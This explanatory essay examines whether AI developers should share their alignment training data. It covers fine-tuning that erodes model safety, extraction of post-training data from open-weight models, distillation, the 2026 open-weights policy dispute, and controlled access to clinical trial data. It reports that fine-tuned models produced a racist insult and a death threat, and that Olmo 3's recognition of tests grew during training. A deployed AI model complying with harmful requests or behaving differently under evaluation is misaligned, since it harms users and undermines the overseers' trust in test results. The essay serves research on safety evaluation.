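The researchers tested the models on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes on Dolly had harmful scores between 73% and 82% when only the random seed changed. Scores also varied when the researchers repeatedly tested a single model with some randomness in its word choice, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. One model refused to write a racist insult one time and wrote it another time.

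A 9-point range among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, two methods tested once each would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With five runs each, a difference of 5 or 6 points would be enough. These are rough figures for the worst case in the study. They don't apply directly to a model like OLMo 2, because harmful scores close to zero usually vary much less.

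Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made both open models less safe in every combination they tried, so the drop in safety is not an artefact of noise. It's less clear how much safety training the models had before fine-tuning. They describe the models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions.

The study gives reason to doubt claims that a method has restored safety when they rest on small differences between single training runs. A developer might fine-tune a model once, add safety examples in a second run, and report that the harmful score fell from 16% to 12%. The drop could be a real improvement or chance variation from the random seed. The hospital should ask for several training runs of each version, the range of scores, and the settings used to generate replies. The large effects reported for bad safety data, such as the near-tripling of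 Llama 3's harmful score with random BeaverTails examples, are much more convincing than small differences between good datasets.

A restored refusal rate can also hide worse failures. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and found that it complied with fewer harmful requests than before, which a test that counts only refusals would record as an improvement. But when it did comply, some of its replies, including a death threat, were more toxic than any they had seen from the original model.

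They also couldn't tell why the refusals had increased. OpenAI's log showed that the company evaluated the new model against its usage policies, and they suspect that it added other safeguards during or after training. Such safeguards would benefit a hospital that uses the service, but researchers could then learn little from the result about the effect of the fine-tuning data.

### What closed data cost researchers

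Three of the studies discussed earlier had to work around unpublished alignment data. Fang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues could run key comparisons only on OLMo models, and Hsiung and colleagues had to build their own safety-trained version of Llama 2. All three got results, but for models that may differ from the ones most people use. Casper and colleagues describe a related problem with removing dangerous material from pre-training data, which worked well in some studies and failed in a test on gpt-oss. Researchers can't easily tell whether the method failed or the developer applied it too lightly, because model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed or how much computing it spent doing so. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight safety needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

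Ai2 goes further and publishes the whole path from raw data to finished model, so that others can trace a behaviour to its source and change the training at any stage. For example, Feng and colleagues could locate where in training Olmo 3's test recognition increased because Ai2 had released the model after each stage. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ram Bharadwaj points out that Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think allow an even closer comparison. They have the same base model and the same data at every post-training stage, and differ only in how long the training continued, so new data can't explain any difference in their behaviour. Nobody outside the company could establish this for two versions of a closed model.

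Open data also let researchers trace behaviour to individual examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used the public Tulu 3 mixture to look for the examples that most influence a model's safety, and measured the results on nine tests. It set aside 300 harmful prompts for finding these examples, a sensible precaution when the training data and the tests have common origins.

These are strong arguments for having some fully open models, and weaker ones for requiring every developer to publish everything. Much depends on what an outsider wants to do:

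| Aim | What an outsider needs |
| --- | --- |
| Repeat the training | the starting weights, all the post-training data, code, settings and any models used to score replies |
| Repeat a safety test | the finished model, the same prompts and grader, and the settings for generating replies |
| Check safety on unfamiliar requests | the finished model, new prompts, and preferably an overlap check against the training data |
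| Find out which data caused a behaviour | the relevant training data and, ideally, the model before and after each stage |

To repeat the training, researchers need much more than the safety examples, because the mathematics and conversation data change the same weights. Even with all the data, training with a different random seed may produce a model with a noticeably different harmful score. Researchers can repeat a published test without the training data, but any contamination that affected the original score will also affect theirs.

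Most fine-tuners only need to know whether their own model is safe enough to use. The hospital can find that out with new questions, several training runs and careful grading, without seeing the developer's examples. If the model isn't safe enough, the developer's data might help the hospital understand and repair the damage.

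## What competitors would gain, and what released models already reveal

If a developer publishes its safety examples so that the hospital can use them, rival developers can use them too. Companies spend a lot on post-training data and try hard to keep it from competitors. But anyone who has a model's weights can recover a good deal of that data, and competitors probably want other parts of it more than the safety examples.

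### What developers pay for and try to hide

The clearest public figures on the cost of training data are for Google's spending on Scale AI, a company that hires people to write and grade such data. Google spent about $150 million in 2024, according to Storyboard18. It planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to TelecomLive's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, which relays a Reuters report. These sums cover every kind of labelled data, and developers don't seem to publish what they spend on safety examples alone.

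A rough estimate for safety examples is much lower. If an expert who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to write and check one reply, 10,000 examples would cost $500,000, or 0.25% of what Google planned to pay Scale in a year. The cost would be higher if several specialists had to discuss each reply, and far lower if a model wrote the replies and a classifier checked them, as with many of NVIDIA's.

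Companies also worry about what their data orders reveal. A supplier sees which subjects a customer wants covered, how the customer instructs writers and what the customer considers a good reply. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, and Google planned to stop using the supplier. Storyboard18 reports that large technology companies were concerned Meta might learn their research priorities. OpenAI also phased out its work with Scale, but Fortune (2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson gave another reason, that the company needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide.

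Less than a year later, Meta had a similar problem with another supplier. Hackers attacked Mercor, a data company worth $10 billion, through a poisoned version of an open-source library. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic started investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests that the attack may have exposed the methods behind leading language models. Keeping alignment data secret therefore also depends on the security of contractors that work for several competitors at once.

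Safety examples reveal a developer's policies more than its research plans. They show which questions about drugs the model should answer, and when a request for help with a colleague's email becomes a request to break into the account. A competitor could copy these decisions. A journalist or lawyer could search the data for decisions that look bad, which may worry the developer more than the competitor does.

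### Recovering training data from a model

Developers mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends, usually with markers introduced in post-training. When prompted with these markers, an open-weight model tends to generate conversations like those in its post-training data. Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B this way, then searched the 939,000 supervised examples that Ai2 publishes for the closest match to each sample.

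The number of matches depends on how one compares the texts. A common measure counts the single-character changes that turn one text into the other:

string similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer text)

By a common standard, a text with a score above 0.9 counts as memorised. Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The embedding score of two texts is the cosine similarity of their lists, and they counted a score above 0.95 as a match.

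In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question from its training data with the same correct answer and nearly the same working, but with different wrong options. The string similarity was only 0.70, while the embedding score was 0.99. In another, it reproduced a question about a bank loan without the multiple-choice options or the reasoning. The string similarity was 0.43, but the embedding score was 0.97. Such copies are about as useful for training a model as the originals.

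Almost none of the samples counted as memorised when measured by string similarity. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that comparing meanings instead finds at least ten times as many matches.

However, their measure of copying is lenient. It counts a problem about a 54-inch-tall girl with a brother as a match for one about a 55-inch-tall girl with a sister, though two people could write those problems independently. Some similarity is also normal, since samples produced without the conversation format had an average best score of 0.857, compared with 0.892 with it. The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold by looking at examples, so the exact number of matches depends on their judgement.

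### Training on the recovered examples

A competitor would care more about whether the recovered data can train a model. To test this, Barbero and colleagues trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on about 930,000 recovered examples and compared it with a version they had trained on the originals:

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General reasoning (BBH) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
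| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

Training on the recovered data produced about the same scores on most tests as training on the original data, even though the recovered data contained only 850 million tokens against 1.3 billion. The large exception was instruction-following, where the score fell from 0.66 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspect that their method recovered too few instruction-following examples. They also used Gemini 2.5, a Google model, to filter and process the recovered examples, so some of the data's quality may have come from Gemini.

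None of these tests measured safety, so they don't show whether a competitor could recover a developer's way of handling dangerous requests. A competitor probably could to some extent, since Fang and colleagues had models write their own safety examples, and these worked well in fine-tuning.

OLMo 2 also reproduced its training examples unevenly, some closely and others hardly at all. It did better on examples that appeared in several versions or resembled material from earlier in its training. A request about a rare hazard is unlikely to do either. Secrecy therefore probably protects unusual examples best, and the hospital would find those hardest to replace.

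Models can reproduce reinforcement-learning prompts as well. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on public mathematics questions, repeated some of them word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to predict the questions. Yet during training the model became about a million times more likely to produce some of the questions. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 questions, recovered the same number of questions from it, and used those to train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 7B, which did about as well as the first on four mathematics tests.

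Supervised fine-tuning raises a similar puzzle, because developers often train only on the replies and models still learn the requests. Barbero and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Let Q be a request and A its reply. A training step with learning rate η moves the weights in the direction that makes A more probable given Q, and this changes the probability of Q by roughly

change in log P(Q) ≈ η × ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

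where ∇ marks the direction in which to move the weights to increase each quantity fastest. If the two directions partly agree, their product is positive, and learning the reply also teaches the model the request. They present this as speculation.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies attackers who tamper with some of the fine-tuning data beforehand. In one setting, the researchers recovered 19% of the instructions almost word for word. Training only on replies reduced the leak, but tampering still made it worse in most cases.

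### Closed models keep more

Barbero and colleagues tested only open models. The developer of a closed model usually adds the conversation format on its own servers, so a user can't start the model off in the same way. Barbero and colleagues think imitating the format from outside would be harder but may be possible.

People have already extracted at least one training document from a closed model. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning (quoted in Willison, 2025). She said the extracted versions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. A document used to define a model's character is probably much easier to recover than one safety example among thousands.

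Anthropic had already planned to publish the text and released the full version in January 2026. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that the text is over 35,000 tokens long and that its licence effectively puts it in the public domain. So at least one leading developer doesn't mind competitors reading its general policy. Competitors would still learn something from the training examples, because a statement of values doesn't settle every specific question, such as what to say about sleeping tablets.

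Keeping alignment data secret protects developers of open-weight models the least, because a competitor with the weights can already recover many of the common examples. The people who fine-tune these models also need the data most, because no fine-tuning service adds safety examples for them.

### Learning from a competitor's replies

A competitor can also get useful training data without recovering the original developer's examples. It can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. To distil safety behaviour, it could send thousands of risky requests to the developer's finished model, record the replies and train on them. NVIDIA used open models from Google and OpenAI to help produce some of its own safety data, and the replies from those models reflect some of Google's and OpenAI's decisions.

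Barbero and colleagues point out that distillation may also pass on the original training data. If a model tends to reproduce its training examples, a second model trained on its outputs is partly trained on those examples too. Keeping a dataset private therefore gives limited protection once many people can use the model.

The worse reply in each preference pair, the rubric used to score attempts, and the list of subjects the developer considered important are hard to infer from a model's replies alone. Publishing the full safety set would give competitors all three. Publishing only the requests and preferred replies would reveal much less, especially if the model is open-weight, because anyone can already query it without limit.

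Developers have a better reason to keep mathematics and programming data secret. OpenAI withheld such data when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) describes the company as publishing the weights while keeping its most valuable intellectual property private.

### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

Distillation was at the centre of a public argument in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distilling American models.

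Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI objected to distillation and wanted a national framework for open models, but had not explained how that framework would work. Critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, saw a risk that safety rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

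On 24 July, a group of companies led by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the government not to restrict open-weight models. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published, argues that openness lets more people find weaknesses and develop safeguards. It defends distillation as a normal technique and says targeted laws and contracts should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed a little later. The published version lists more than 200 signatories.

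Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied ever asking for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for action against "industrial-scale distillation", tighter controls on chip exports to China, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

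Neither text mentions alignment data. The letter comes closest, asking policymakers to invest in "shared training assets (datasets, tools, evaluation frameworks)", but it doesn't ask the signatories to release their own data. NVIDIA, which publishes much of its safety data, signed the same letter as Meta, which has not published the alignment data for its Llama models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google still depend on closed models, as Anthropic does, so signing committed them to very little disclosure.

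The letter's argument supports more sharing than it proposes. To improve an open-weight model's safeguards, outsiders need to know how the developer built them, and the weights alone don't show this. Amodei's doubts also lend some support to sharing. Good safety examples would help people who fine-tune open models keep them safe, though they wouldn't stop a user who wants to remove the safeguards.

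### The case for public alignment methods

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the most direct case for sharing. It proposes that governments publish their alignment methods and keep private the methods that make models more capable. If the United States finds a better way to detect deception and keeps it secret, its rivals continue to build less safe systems, and an accident with one of those could hurt everyone. The post argues that publishing the method would give up almost no strategic advantage, because alignment methods don't help anyone build a larger model.

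The post lists training code, procedures, test results and benchmarks among the things to publish, but not training data. It also proposes that outsiders be able to reproduce the work before a system goes into use. They could not reproduce post-training without the data, so the proposal seems to require more disclosure than it states.

Its claim that alignment gives no competitive advantage is more convincing for governments than for companies. A hospital choosing between two models would pay more for one that carefully answers the woman with the sleeping tablets than for one that refuses, and the developer may have spent a lot getting this right. If the developer publishes the examples, patients benefit whichever model their hospital chooses, but competitors get the improvement for free. Economists would call this a public good that companies have too little reason to supply. Governments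 could pay for a shared safety dataset, which would fit the open-weights letter's request without requiring any company to give up its own.

The post acknowledges that some methods improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its replies, makes the model both safer and more useful. For these methods, the post suggests removing the details that matter for capability and accepting a small loss where that isn't possible.

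Some people who want the United States and China to regulate AI together would go much further and make nearly all frontier research public, including code and experiments. They would still keep model weights and a significant share of the training data secure. They argue that companies would have less reason to race towards risky new methods if competitors could immediately copy them. Leading companies would probably resist, because they would lose much of what sets them apart.

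### What sharing only the safety data would cost

Developers can separate most safety examples from the rest by subject. These examples make up less than 2% of the post-training samples that NVIDIA counts for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A competitor that received them would still have to get its mathematics, programming and tool-use data elsewhere.

The separation is harder for reasoning models, because a safety example may include the thinking that leads to the reply. Barbero and colleagues note that such reasoning can itself be useful training data. A developer could remove it, or share only the requests and let each fine-tuner's model write its own reasoning and replies. Competitors would then get a list of risky questions, which is useful but hardly what makes a leading model good. But the fine-tuner would have to check the replies and would lose the developer's judgement on borderline cases.

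A competitor that uses published alignment training data saves at most what it would have spent on a comparable set. If it could write 10,000 good examples for $500,000, publication saves it that money and perhaps some months of work. This matters little to a company that planned to spend $200 million with one data supplier. It matters more to a small developer, which is less of a threat and whose models may need the help most. The estimate doesn't apply to examples that competitors can't easily reproduce, such as decisions by a panel of toxicologists.

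The developer would also have to prepare the data. If one person can check 60 examples an hour for personal details, hazardous content and reasoning worth keeping private, reviewing NVIDIA's set of 44,091 would take them about 735 hours, or between four and five months. Getting legal permission to share the data may be harder, because some private datasets belong to other companies.

The developer benefits if its open-weight model stays safe after others fine-tune it, since people may blame the developer when it doesn't. NVIDIA benefits further because it sells the chips people use to train and run models. A company that mainly sells access to a closed model gains much less, particularly if it trains that model on the same safety data.

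These differences are a reason to ask developers which examples would harm them if shared, and how, instead of accepting or rejecting a general claim of secrecy. Drug companies already have to explain this kind of harm when they want to withhold parts of their clinical trial reports.

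## How controlled access to clinical trial data works

Drug companies send regulators reports that describe a trial's methods and results, often over thousands of pages. Anyone who wants to redo the analysis or ask a new question also needs the patient-level data, which record each patient's treatment, test results and side effects. Companies share these data under controlled access, the usual name for gated access in medicine. They have done this for more than a decade, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how many applicants succeed, how long they wait, and what happens when someone breaks the terms.

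### Why companies began sharing

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had particular reason to share its trial data. In 2001, a paper on its Study 329 described the antidepressant paroxetine as effective and well tolerated in adolescents, although the drug had not beaten placebo on either of the trial's two main measures. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2004 for hiding unfavourable results about paroxetine in young people. In 2012, GSK paid $3 billion to settle US charges that included promoting the drug for under-18s. Meanwhile, Roche was under pressure to release data from its trials of Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled at great expense.

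GSK launched ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, a site for requesting trial data, in 2013, and Roche, Novartis and Boehringer Ingelheim joined in 2014, according to the National Academies' *Data-Sharing Platforms* (2020), the record of a 2019 workshop. The dates suggest that GSK and Roche hoped to win back trust. In 2014, Johnson & Johnson instead asked the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project to handle requests for its trial data.

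Outside pressure has grown since then. Vivli, a non-profit whose sharing platform opened in 2018, points out that funders such as the Gates Foundation now require their grantees to share patient-level data, and that leading medical journals expect a data-sharing statement. It also cites surveys in which most trial participants want others to use their data if there are adequate safeguards.

### One request from start to finish

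Suppose a geriatrician suspects that a newer sleeping tablet causes more falls than an older one in people over 75. No single trial included enough people of that age, so she wants to combine data from four trials from three companies.

She starts by searching for the trials. Vivli (2026) lists 8,711 studies with 6.37 million participants. If a platform doesn't list a trial she needs, she can ask the owner about it, but owners often refuse. According to ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's *Metrics* (2024), researchers had asked about 1,791 unlisted trials through the site by September 2022, and companies had turned down 1,034 of them. These refusals come before there is a proposal to review, so they don't count towards the site's approval rate.

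Next she writes a proposal. YODA asks for the names, affiliations and funding of everyone involved, a summary for the public, a detailed analysis plan, a timetable and a plan for publishing the results. Joseph Ross of Yale said at the workshop that the analysis plan lets other researchers compare what an applicant promised with what she later publishes. About 80% of YODA's requests needed administrative corrections before approval, and about 30% needed scientific ones.

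Yale's reviewers take about two weeks to check that the purpose is clear, that the data can answer the question, and that the answer would add to medical knowledge. Meanwhile, the company checks whether it can supply the data, whether patients' privacy would be safe, and whether someone else is already using the same data for similar work.

If the proposal passes, the geriatrician's university signs a data use agreement. Such agreements typically forbid applicants to identify patients or pass the data to anyone else. Ross said negotiating the agreement adds more time than any other step at YODA, often three months or more. Vivli avoids this delay with a standard agreement that applicants can't negotiate. That seems to put off few applicants, since by October 2026 institutions had signed 1,099 agreements and only 11 had fallen through.

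The companies then remove or blur details that could identify a patient. This is hardest for rare diseases, where an age and a country may be enough to single someone out. The companies also use different formats, so one may have recorded falls as separate events and another only as injuries.

Each company on Vivli decides whether applicants may download its data or must use a secure research environment, a remote computer where they can analyse the data but not take them away. If any of the three companies requires the secure environment, the geriatrician will have to do the combined analysis there. YODA always uses a secure platform. If some of the data she needs are on one platform and the rest are elsewhere, she may not be able to combine them at all. Rebecca Li, Vivli's director, said at the workshop that this frustrates users and limits what they can analyse.

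Finally, the geriatrician exports her results and writes them up. Vivli expects requests to lead to a published analysis of a specific hypothesis. YODA publishes every request once the agreement is signed, so readers can learn about projects that never produced a paper.

### What the owner decides and what a panel decides

A company has an interest in who gets its data, because an applicant might find a side effect the company missed or help a competitor. An independent panel has no such interest, but it lacks some of the company's knowledge, such as whether the patients' consent forms allow sharing and whether the trial recorded the data an applicant needs, for example on falls.

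Most platforms therefore involve both. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and its member companies originally chose the site's review panel, which outsiders did not regard as truly independent. In 2015 the site approached Wellcome, a British research charity, about running the panel. Wellcome also runs a panel for Vivli, though some Vivli members prefer to use their own.

An independent panel can still only approve access to data that the company is willing and able to supply. On ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, Wellcome and the company check each proposal before the panel sees it. Of the 757 proposals submitted by April 2024, this check stopped two because of a conflict of interest or competitive risk, and another 24 because they didn't meet other requirements. The panel either rejected or advised resubmitting 91 proposals. Commercial objections to formal proposals are rare on this site, but companies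 had already decided which trials to list.

Vivli gives a more detailed picture of how owners use their discretion, because it publishes refusals with the company's name and the reason. These are some of the reasons in the list that Vivli (2026) published in April. Each refusal is one company's answer to one request, so a request to three companies can appear three times:

| Reason for refusal | Refusals |
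| --- | --- |
| Legal, contractual or consent terms prevent sharing | 74 |
| Outside the company's sharing policy | 40 |
| The trial did not collect the data needed | 26 |
| Competes with the company's own publication plan | 25 |
| Commercial or litigious aim | 19 |
| Conflict of interest and competitive risk | 15 |
| Someone could probably identify a patient | 10 |

Companies cited their own publication plans or competition four times as often as the risk of identifying a patient. Privacy probably matters more than this ratio suggests, because consent terms also protect patients. Even so, companies put their own planned papers ahead of 25 applicants' requests, for reasons unrelated to protecting anyone.

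Companies can also judge the same request differently. One team wanted to study how patients' histories affect their response to antidepressants and placebo. GSK refused because the project competed with its publication plan, while Pfizer classed the aim as commercial or litigious and outside its policy. In another case, Boehringer Ingelheim turned down a proposal to measure how easily someone could re-identify patients in public, anonymised trial data. The proposal may well have been outside the company's sharing policy, but the study would have tested a safeguard that all these platforms rely on.

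A panel of outsiders isn't necessarily stricter. By November 2019, YODA had received 134 applications, approved 117 and rejected none, although it had closed some because the data were missing or the company could not provide them. Duke University's panel for Bristol Myers Squibb trials had rejected only one proposal that its representative could recall, because another group had already published the same study. The panel more often asked applicants to add a statistician or another specialist to their team.

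### How many applicants get data

The figures from ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com follow proposals through every stage:

| Stage reached by April 2024 | Proposals | Share of those submitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 757 | 100% |
| Met the requirements | 593 | 78% |
| Approved by the panel | 484 | 64% |
| Agreement signed | 384 | 51% |
| Data ready | 374 | 49% |
| Results published | 129 | 17% |

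218 applicants withdrew or stopped replying before the data were ready, nearly twice as many as the 117 whom reviewers turned down or told to resubmit. Vivli's figures for 1 October 2026 look similar. Of 2,233 requests, it counts 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied and 865 as withdrawn by the researcher. The categories overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Vivli doesn't give the reasons for withdrawal. Some applicants probably realised the data wouldn't answer their question, and others may have run out of time or patience.

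Access through Vivli takes a few months on average, and longer when a request involves several companies. For proposals submitted to ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com in 2021, the initial checks took an average of two months, the panel review one month, and finalizing the agreement 1.4 months. The average time from submission to access was 5.5 months, but this is based on the only four proposals that had reached access at the time of the calculation. According to the site, the agreement can be finalized much faster if the applicant's institution accepts the standard wording.

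Approved requests often lead to no paper, at least for several years. A 2021 study of six platforms found request figures for four of them, which had approved 586 of 1,201 requests. Of those approved, 95 (about 16%) had led to a peer-reviewed paper, partly because many projects were still recent. On ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, 19.5% of approved requests had produced a paper at the time of the study. By April 2024, the site reported publications from 129 of the 374 projects for which it had prepared data, or 34%. Vivli now counts 646 publications, though one request can lead to several.

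### Few people check the original results

Few researchers have requested trial data to check companies' claims, which is what campaigners for open data hoped they would do. Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016) reports that by 2016 researchers had requested data from only 15.5% of the 3,255 trials on three platforms. Of the 113 projects with signed agreements, five aimed to validate a trial's main result. In the 2021 study, four of 586 approved requests were for reanalyses or attempts to confirm earlier findings, and most of the others were for answering new questions or developing methods.

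A single check can still matter a great deal. In 2015, a team led by Joanna Le Noury published a reanalysis of Study 329 in the medical journal *BMJ*. They followed the trial's original plan and found that paroxetine worked no better than placebo in adolescents. They also found more serious harms, including more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, some of which the 2001 paper had put under the vague heading "emotional lability". To find such cases, they had to read the forms doctors filled in for individual patients. GSK let them view the forms, about 77,000 pages, only through a remote system, and they managed to check about a third of the patients.

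Ross reported in 2019 that replications using YODA's data had supported the original studies. Johnson & Johnson funds YODA, but there is no particular reason to doubt him. Errors as serious as those in Study 329 may be uncommon, or the few people who check may not be looking at the worst trials. Some who try to check can't get the data. Among the requests made through Vivli, Regeneron refused a proposal to reanalyse survival in major cancer trials because it considered the work outside its policy, and Daiichi Sankyo refused a wider reanalysis project because of ongoing regulatory work.

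### What happened when users broke the terms

YODA had no known privacy breaches by 2019. UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, provides the best recent evidence on enforcement. It runs a long-term health study rather than drug trials, but it uses similar controls. Researchers must be affiliated with a recognised institution, and UK Biobank reviews their projects. The institution signs a contract that forbids it to pass on the data and requires it to delete them when the project ends.

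On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank by email that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff then found more than 160 listings that mentioned the project, according to the investigating committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three offered records of individual participants, without names or addresses. The marketplace's owner, Alibaba, removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, although a contractor working for it was able to obtain an extract connected with one of the listings.

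In two of the three cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. Since 2024, almost all users have had to work on UK Biobank's online platform, which blocks them from downloading the original files. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. The committee believes the sellers altered the data and then exported them as results.

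UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed the listings, and an independent expert concluded that it might never have learned of them without the email. Once it had samples, it could match them to projects by comparing them with its internal records. It banned the institutions it considered responsible, but one case, involving a hospital, is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing contained identifiers from the banned hospital's project, but the dataset that hospital obtained from the seller had been supplied to a different hospital. UK Biobank also relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts, which it could do little to verify from Britain.

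Researchers who had done nothing wrong suffered most. On 23 April UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and stopped analyses that were already running. It told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, then announced a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads of results. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that by late October an outside security firm had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. Researchers told UK Biobank that the closure threatened thesis deadlines and funding milestones, and people with new projects could not apply.

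Checking every file before it leaves would have prevented this kind of export, but UK Biobank estimates that doing so by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It plans to begin with limited manual checks and introduce an automated system in 2027.

UK Biobank has much less control over data that left its systems before 2024. It allowed about 1,500 institutions to download participants' records, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted them after their contracts ended. Some researchers have also published records by accident, usually by uploading them to the code-sharing site GitHub along with their analysis. UK Biobank can't retrieve these copies, but it can use access to newer data as leverage. Collins, its chief executive, says only institutions that have met their deletion obligations will regain access to the platform.

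Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the case that reviewing people before they get access is not enough, and that oversight has to continue afterwards. That seems right, since UK Biobank had approved the projects involved and the weak points were shared accounts and unchecked exports. The harm appears to have been limited, partly because the stolen records contained no names. UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation, and by 22 May only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw.

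### Where the comparison with alignment data is weak

The hospital that wants safety examples for its discharge-letter model would probably fail Vivli's review at the first step. Vivli supports research that leads to a published analysis, and its members can refuse requests with commercial aims. The hospital wants a safer product for its own doctors and may never publish anything. A company that fine-tunes models for paying customers would be even less likely to pass. Reviewers of requests for safety examples would need to ask different questions, such as what the model is for and who can use it.

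The dangers also differ. Controlled access to trial data mainly protects patients' privacy, and a company can remove names and exact dates while keeping most of what a researcher needs. The most dangerous alignment data is hazardous because of its content. Deleting the key steps from a laboratory protocol makes it safer to share but also removes what made the example informative. If such a protocol leaks, banning the institution responsible doesn't stop the people who now have it. But a months-long review would be hard to justify on safety grounds for an ordinary safety example, such as the reply about sleeping tablets.

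Trade secrecy looks like a closer match because drug companies also worry about competitors, but patents usually stop a rival that has read the trial data from selling the drug. An AI company could train on a competitor's examples the day it received them. So the small number of refusals for competitive risk in medicine is only modest evidence that AI developers could share as freely. Those refusals do show that companies can raise such objections case by case and give a reason each time.

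Delay also matters more for AI than for clinical trials. Trial data from 2015 can still answer a question about a drug that doctors prescribe today, but a hospital that waited five and a half months for safety examples might find that the developer had already released a newer model.

The comparison works best for researchers who want to know whether a developer's data overlap with a safety test, or which examples caused a behaviour. Like the geriatrician, they want findings they can publish, and they could work in a secure environment and leave with a table of results. The hospital would need to leave with a trained model, which is much harder to check than a table because it might reproduce the examples it learned from.

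## When a model trained on restricted data is itself restricted

Suppose a developer gives the hospital 1,000 safety examples on condition that nobody else sees them. The hospital mixes them with its 9,000 letters, trains the model and deletes the files. Deleting the files keeps the examples secret only if nobody can extract them from the model. But Barbero and colleagues recovered a good deal of OLMo 2's post-training data by prompting it. Organisations that hold medical data have the same problem when researchers train models on patients' records, and several now have rules about who may keep or share the trained models.

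### The NIH rule on generative models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives researchers access to individual people's genomic data if they apply and accept an agreement. They may not pass the data, or any "data derivative", to people outside the approved application unless NIH agrees in writing. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), an NIH notice from 28 March, extends this restriction to generative models trained on the data, and to their weights, by counting both as derivatives.

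Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. But they may share a model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes. Anyone who needs it for longer can ask to renew the project. The notice is slightly inconsistent about training, which it first lists as a violation of the agreement and then permits.

NIH worries that a model may memorise genomic data and leak it. Leaking much less than a whole genome can still do harm. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's genetic data checks whether the model predicts that data unusually well, which suggests that it was used in training. If the training data came from a study of people with a hereditary heart disease, the attacker learns that the person probably has the disease. The same attack on the hospital's model would reveal only that the developer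 had written a training example about sleeping tablets.

### A temporary pause that has lasted

Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the restriction as a temporary pause. The agency asked how serious the risk of leakage is and which techniques could reduce it, and accepted responses until 16 July.

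One well-known technique is differential privacy. During training, the program limits how far any single example can move the weights, and adds random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and S any set of possible trained models. The training is differentially private if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including an example can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. This would suit the hospital badly. The model could still learn from hundreds of similar refusals, but it could learn very little from the only example about a rare hazard, and rare hazards are the best reason to ask for the developer's data in the first place.

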